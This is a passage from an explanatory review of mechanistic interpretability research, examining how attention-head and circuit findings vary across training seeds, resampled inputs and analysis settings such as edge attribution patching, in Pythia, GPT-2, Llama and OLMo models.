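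A second method picked out the same two runs. The researchers described the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while seeds 3 and 4 skipped a state and later fell back to an earlier one. Both departed from the usual order long before their scores dropped. The method is not yet useful for stopping bad runs early, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

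Two unstable runs out of ten is a rate of 20%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 51%. None of the 40 smaller networks was an outlier. Someone who trained only one network of the largest size might therefore have a substantial chance of getting an unusual one, and might not notice without other seeds for comparison.

### When attention heads form, and where

Most interpretability work on these seeds is about attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads are useful for predicting text and simple to detect, so they are a fairly easy test of whether findings carry over between seeds.

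The study used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). For each of these 36 networks, Trott ran ten English stories through 16 checkpoints and recorded the highest average attention that any head gave to the previous token. This maximum rose sharply between about steps 512 and 2,000 at all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variation. In larger networks, the rise started slightly earlier and reached higher values.

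The average correlation between the curves of two seeds of the same size was 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. The Pythia runs also have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a difference of several hundred steps between seeds could go unnoticed. The data show that these heads form at roughly the same time, perhaps within a factor of two.

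The layer where previous-token heads formed was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter networks, which have six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The layer varied more across network sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether they affect the network's predictions.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same regular timing and variable position for a more specialised behaviour. They studied how language models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the original 14-million-parameter network, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the adjective. Disabling these heads' attention patterns made the network's representations of the nouns match human judgements of meaning less closely. Disabling two other heads in the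 layer had a smaller effect.

They then repeated the attention measurements on the nine other seeds, at all 154 checkpoints. The largest changes in attention again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 for about half the seeds and in layer 4 for the rest. A paper on the original network alone might have presented layer 3 as the place where small Pythia models handle ambiguity.

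Rivière and Trott did not disable heads in the other seeds, so nobody knows whether the corresponding heads do the same job there. They also tested altered sentences only in the original network. When they put "sort of" between the adjective and the noun, one of the two heads attended mainly to "of", so it had apparently been following the previous token more than the adjective.

The two studies used the same nine networks, and both found a split between layers 3 and 4. In the unaltered sentences, the adjective always came just before the noun, so the studies may have found many of the same heads. If so, the second result does little to confirm the first. Publishing more papers on the same runs also doesn't increase the number of runs the field has studied.

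### Attention heads in 1,210 retrained networks

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained their own networks, so they could vary the settings. They trained 13 architectures of 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers with each of two optimisers, giving 26 configurations. They used 50 seeds for every configuration except the two of GPT-2 Small, the largest architecture at 124 million parameters, which had five seeds each. This made 1,210 networks in total.

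Training so many networks was practical because they are small and most were trained on only 2 billion tokens. A typical eight-layer version has about 25 million parameters in its layers and nearly as many again in the table that scores each possible next token. One run takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a thousandth of the number in the largest Pythia run.

Head 3 in one network has no special relation to head 3 in another, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Bali and colleagues therefore matched heads by behaviour. They chose one network of each configuration as the anchor and ran 100 prompts through all the networks. For each head, they recorded how much attention every token gave to every earlier token. They compared these patterns with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The stability of an anchor head h is its similarity to the best match in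 the same layer, averaged over the other N − 1 networks:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{h'}\ \bar{s}(h, h'_n)$$

Here h′ₙ is a head in the same layer of network n, and s̄ is the average similarity over the 100 prompts.

In an eight-layer network with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again. Deeper networks had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In networks with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. The effect of depth is harder to isolate in the comparison between 8 and 12 layers than in the others, because the 12-layer networks were also trained on more text, from a different source, and with far fewer seeds.

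The choice of optimiser also mattered. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer networks and in all attention-only networks. It made little difference in the other 2- and 4-layer networks. Prediction quality hardly changed, so comparing it alone would give no reason to prefer either optimiser. How far a finding about heads carries over to other seeds may therefore depend on the optimiser, which many papers mention only in an appendix.

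Bali and colleagues suggest that large weights cause some of the instability. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights (which help to determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. The paper also lists eight correlations for two-layer networks, but these add no evidence because a correlation computed from only two points is always 1 or −1.

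The stability score can make a layer look stable when its heads all behave alike, because any of them will be a good match even if training distributes the work differently each time. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers do resemble their neighbours more, so the lower stability of the middle layers may partly reflect greater variety among their heads. A baseline would help, such as a head's best match in the wrong layer. An unusual anchor network would also distort all 49 of its comparisons. Using each of the 50 networks as the anchor in turn would solve this without further training.

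The score, which measures variation between seeds, also depends on prompt length, which is an analysis setting. It fell sharply as the researchers lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Some of this decline is built into the measure. The first token can attend only to itself, so that part of the pattern is identical in every head, and it counts for more in a short prompt.

### Six networks that retrieve a code word

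Six retrained networks in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) show how hard it can be to tell whether two seeds use the same heads. The networks had 51 million parameters each and learned from simple stories and from exercises in which they had to repeat a code word mentioned earlier. Xu looked for heads whose output began to vary with the code word during training. One network had four such heads, all in the first of its eight layers, while in the other five networks they were in the last three layers.

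The paper concludes that all six networks use different heads. The evidence is good for the first network. Removing the four heads that the method found there cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, and removing four others from the same layer had no effect. The evidence is less clear for the second network. Removing the heads that the method found there cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, but removing the four heads with the same numbers as those found in the first network cut it to 25%. Xu infers that both networks use those four heads.

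That would be a remarkable coincidence, because head numbers are arbitrary and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16. A simpler explanation is that the second network depends on its first layer in general, so removing any four heads there would have done similar damage. Xu's listed controls for this network can't rule this out, because they removed random heads only from the last two layers. Removing a few other sets of four heads from the first layer, which requires no retraining, would show whether these seeds share part of a mechanism.

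### How edge attribution patching works

Variation from the analysis appears when researchers keep the network fixed and repeat the search for a circuit. Many now search with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which quickly estimates how much each connection between components matters.

The search starts with pairs of inputs, one clean and one corrupted. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the clean input might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The corrupted input changes a name so that this answer no longer follows. Researchers also need a measure L of the network's behaviour, such as how much higher it scores "Mary" than "John".

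Researchers find the exact effect of a connection by running the model on the clean input, replacing the connection's value with its value from the corrupted input, and recording how much L changes. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, so repeating this for each one on every input is very slow.

Edge attribution patching replaces this experiment with an estimate. Running the network once on each input shows how much the signal on every connection changes. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which measures how strongly L responds to a small change at each connection. Multiplying the change by the gradient estimates the effect for each connection, so a few passes cover them all.

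The estimate fails if the response levels off. Suppose that L rises with a signal z until z = 1 and then stays flat, so L = min(z, 1). The clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0. The true effect of the replacement is −1, but the gradient at z = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero as well. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In this example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by the change of −3 gives the correct −1. For the connection from component u to component v, the score is

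$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\big(x + \tfrac{k}{m}(x' - x)\big)$$

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted inputs, x and x′ are the vectors representing those inputs, m is the number of points, and ∇_v L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. The result is still approximate in a real network, because moving from x to x′ changes all the signals together, while the exact experiment changes only one.

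Finally, researchers combine each connection's scores over all inputs, usually as a sum or mean, and keep the connections with the largest combined scores as the circuit. The inputs, corruption, number of points, method of combining scores and cut-off are all analysis settings.

### How much circuits change when the network does not

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Both Llama models have about a billion parameters, so only GPT-2 is small. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and continuing a date range with a later year.

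In GPT-2, the exact effect of a typical connection varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With the fast estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. With 100 inputs, a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of that size would matter little for strong connections, but it can easily move connections near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

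The resampling test described earlier, a bootstrap, shows how often this happens. For each model and task, the researchers drew the 100 samples from the original dataset, allowing repeats. In a separate test, they generated new datasets for the same task. The table shows the average overlap between circuits (shared connections as a fraction of those in either circuit) and the circuit error (the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers).

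| Task and model | Overlap, resampled inputs | Overlap, new inputs | Circuit error, resampled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% |
| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 21% |
| Right name, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% |
| Right name, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Right name, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 75% |
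| Verb agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% |

Two circuits of 20 connections with an overlap of 0.33 share ten connections. The perfect result in the last row means less than the others because that circuit has only one connection. Without that circuit, the average for resampled inputs falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

Circuits agreed more on new inputs than on resampled ones, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset. The two columns should be similar if the datasets are equally large and come from the same source. For Llama on the name task, circuit error was also much higher with resampled inputs (66%) than with new ones (15%). The datasets probably differed in size or content, so the lower agreement on resampled inputs may exaggerate how much a circuit would change if another group collected its own data.

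Some of these circuits were also poor explanations. On the name task, one analysis of Llama produced a circuit with 7 connections and another produced one with 117, but each gave a different answer from the full model on 64% of inputs. Neither seems to have captured the mechanism, so the difference between them is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. But accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. The circuits for later years had much lower errors, and they overlapped less than those for verb agreement.

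Changing the analysis settings had even larger effects. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on Llama Instruct, varying how they estimated effects, how they combined scores, and which values they substituted for the original signals. On the later-year task, the circuits had 10 to 33 connections. The overlap between the most typical circuit and each of the other six ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. Five of these six had an error of 20%, so the usual measure of quality would not have helped in choosing between them.

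In GPT-2, however, the circuits mostly came from the same small part of the network and varied much more in which of its connections they included. The researchers varied many settings at once on the later-year task and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections, or 1.4%, appeared in any of them. Four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, according to the paper's table, although its text gives seven. Two random sets of 20 connections would almost never share even one.

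Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their inputs at least 100 times and report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings, test how the circuit changes with different corruptions, and disclose if a mechanism appears only under particular settings. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8.

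In their bootstrap results, only the circuit with a single connection meets this standard. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits of equal size differ in one connection, their overlap reaches 0.8 only if each has at least nine connections. For smaller circuits, listing how often each connection appeared would be more informative.

### Several valid circuits in one tiny network

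More data would make a circuit search more stable if the instability comes from sampling, but not if the network contains several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. An earlier paper by Méloux and others, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), examined the second possibility in tiny networks trained on logic functions, where researchers can search for every valid circuit. In their later paper, Méloux and colleagues cite this line of work to support the conclusion that several incompatible explanations can pass the field's usual tests.

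An invented network shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

The output is ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and any value above ¼ counts as 1. The whole network is correct on every input, but so is the pair h₁ and h₂ alone, and so is the pair h₃ and h₄ alone. The first pair counts the 1s and cancels the result if there are two. The second pair checks whether one input is larger than the other. Of the 16 possible subsets of these neurons, six are correct on every input.

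Each pair of neurons reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, so a researcher who found only one pair could correctly call it sufficient but would be wrong to call it the mechanism. Running all four possible inputs again would not reveal the mistake. Removing neurons would help, because the network still works when either pair is removed on its own, which shows that neither is necessary.

A single circuit can also have more than one description. The first pair can be said to compute "a or b, but not both" or "whether the number of 1s is odd". The two descriptions agree for two inputs but would lead to different predictions about a network with three inputs.

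Méloux and colleagues found that some overlaps between the circuits found in GPT-2 fell into separate clusters. This would happen if the search jumped between a few alternative circuits, but they point out that a handful of connections near the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

### When one seed may be enough

Repeating everything many times is not always worthwhile. Xu examined this for a common control in circuit research. Researchers compare removing the heads they consider important with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, to show that the damage depends on which heads they chose. The random heads depend on a seed, and papers often report only one draw.

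Xu repeated the control with eight more seeds on three models with about a billion parameters (one of them, OLMoE, has seven billion in total but uses about one billion for each token). They are far larger than the other networks retrained in these studies, and the seeds here selected heads in fixed models, so the results say nothing about retraining. The table shows accuracy on a task that requires the model to continue a repeated sequence:

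| Model | No heads removed | Original seed | Eight more seeds, mean ± standard deviation | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12 ± 0.40% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73 ± 3.49% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02 ± 8.20% | 0.65–28.30% |

The original seed gave a typical result for OLMo. For Pythia, removing random heads with the original seed made the model nine times as accurate, but none of the other eight seeds had such a large effect. Xu looked for a consistent mechanism for this increase, did not find one, and attributed the increase mainly to variation between seeds. Xu concludes that one seed is adequate if the control has a small effect in the expected direction, but that researchers need at least five if the effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

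This rule would have caught the misleading Pythia result, but it can also miss large variation. The eight extra results for Pythia ranged from well below its normal accuracy to well above it, so a single draw could easily have landed near 4%. The control would then have looked small, and a researcher following the rule would have stopped there. One draw can't show that the variation is small. Even for OLMo, where one seed was enough, only the eight extra seeds showed that it was. Since removing heads takes little computation compared with training, five draws seem a reasonable default.

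The paper's main control for OLMoE also seems to need more seeds under this rule. Removing the four heads in the proposed circuit cut accuracy from 4.80% to zero, and removing four random heads cut it to 1.30%, a drop almost three quarters as large. The paper reports only one random draw for this comparison.

Some of Xu's other results depended less on analysis settings. The method counts a head as part of the circuit if its attention to the relevant token exceeds its attention to an average token by a set multiple. In OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 times selected the same four heads. In OLMo, two heads above 100 times accounted for nearly the whole effect, and adding weaker heads changed little. In Pythia, however, the circuit had 3, 6 and 11 heads at thresholds of 50, 30 and 10 times, respectively. A quick test of several thresholds shows whether a model's circuit changes with the threshold,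 as in Pythia, or stays the same, as in OLMoE.

PolyPythias provides evidence that one training seed can be enough. Average accuracy and the approximate timing of learning were so similar in 48 of the 50 runs that one stable run would have given nearly the same results. The position of particular heads and the answers to particular questions varied much more, and most claims about circuits concern details like these.

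### Reporting the two kinds of variation separately

Suppose, as an invented case, that researchers train ten networks and measure the strongest previous-token head in each on five different samples of text. They have fifty measurements. The averages for the ten networks have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated measurements of the same network have a standard deviation of 0.05. The spread between networks includes some measurement noise, which they can subtract:

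$$s^2_{\text{training}} = s^2_{\text{between}} - \frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{B} = 0.10^2 - \frac{0.05^2}{5} = 0.0095$$

Here B is the number of text samples per network. The square root is 0.097, so nearly all the spread between networks comes from training. The standard error of the overall mean is 0.10/√10, or 0.032. Treating all fifty measurements as independent would give about 0.015, less than half the correct value. Adding more networks would improve the estimate, but adding more text samples would hardly help.

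This calculation assumes that the researchers draw new text for each network. If all the networks receive the same prompts, as in the study by Bali and colleagues, an unlucky choice of prompts can shift every result in the same direction. Training networks from more seeds would not reveal this shift, but repeating the whole comparison with a second set of prompts would.

Circuits need a different comparison because they are sets of components, not numbers. Researchers first have to match components between networks by function, and can then compare the overlap between seeds with the overlap between repeated analyses of one network. If two analyses of the same network have an overlap of only 0.56, two different networks with an overlap of 0.50 are almost as similar as the method can show. Without the overlap for the same network, a reader would probably attribute all the disagreement to training.

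A paper can report both kinds of variation in a few lines, as in this example: "We trained ten networks that differed only in their seed. All ten had a head that attended mainly to the previous token. This head was in layer 3 in six networks and in layer 4 in the other four. For each network, we repeated the search on 100 resampled sets of text, and it selected the same head at least 96 times." Researchers who can train only one network can still report the resampling, as long as they limit their conclusion to that network.
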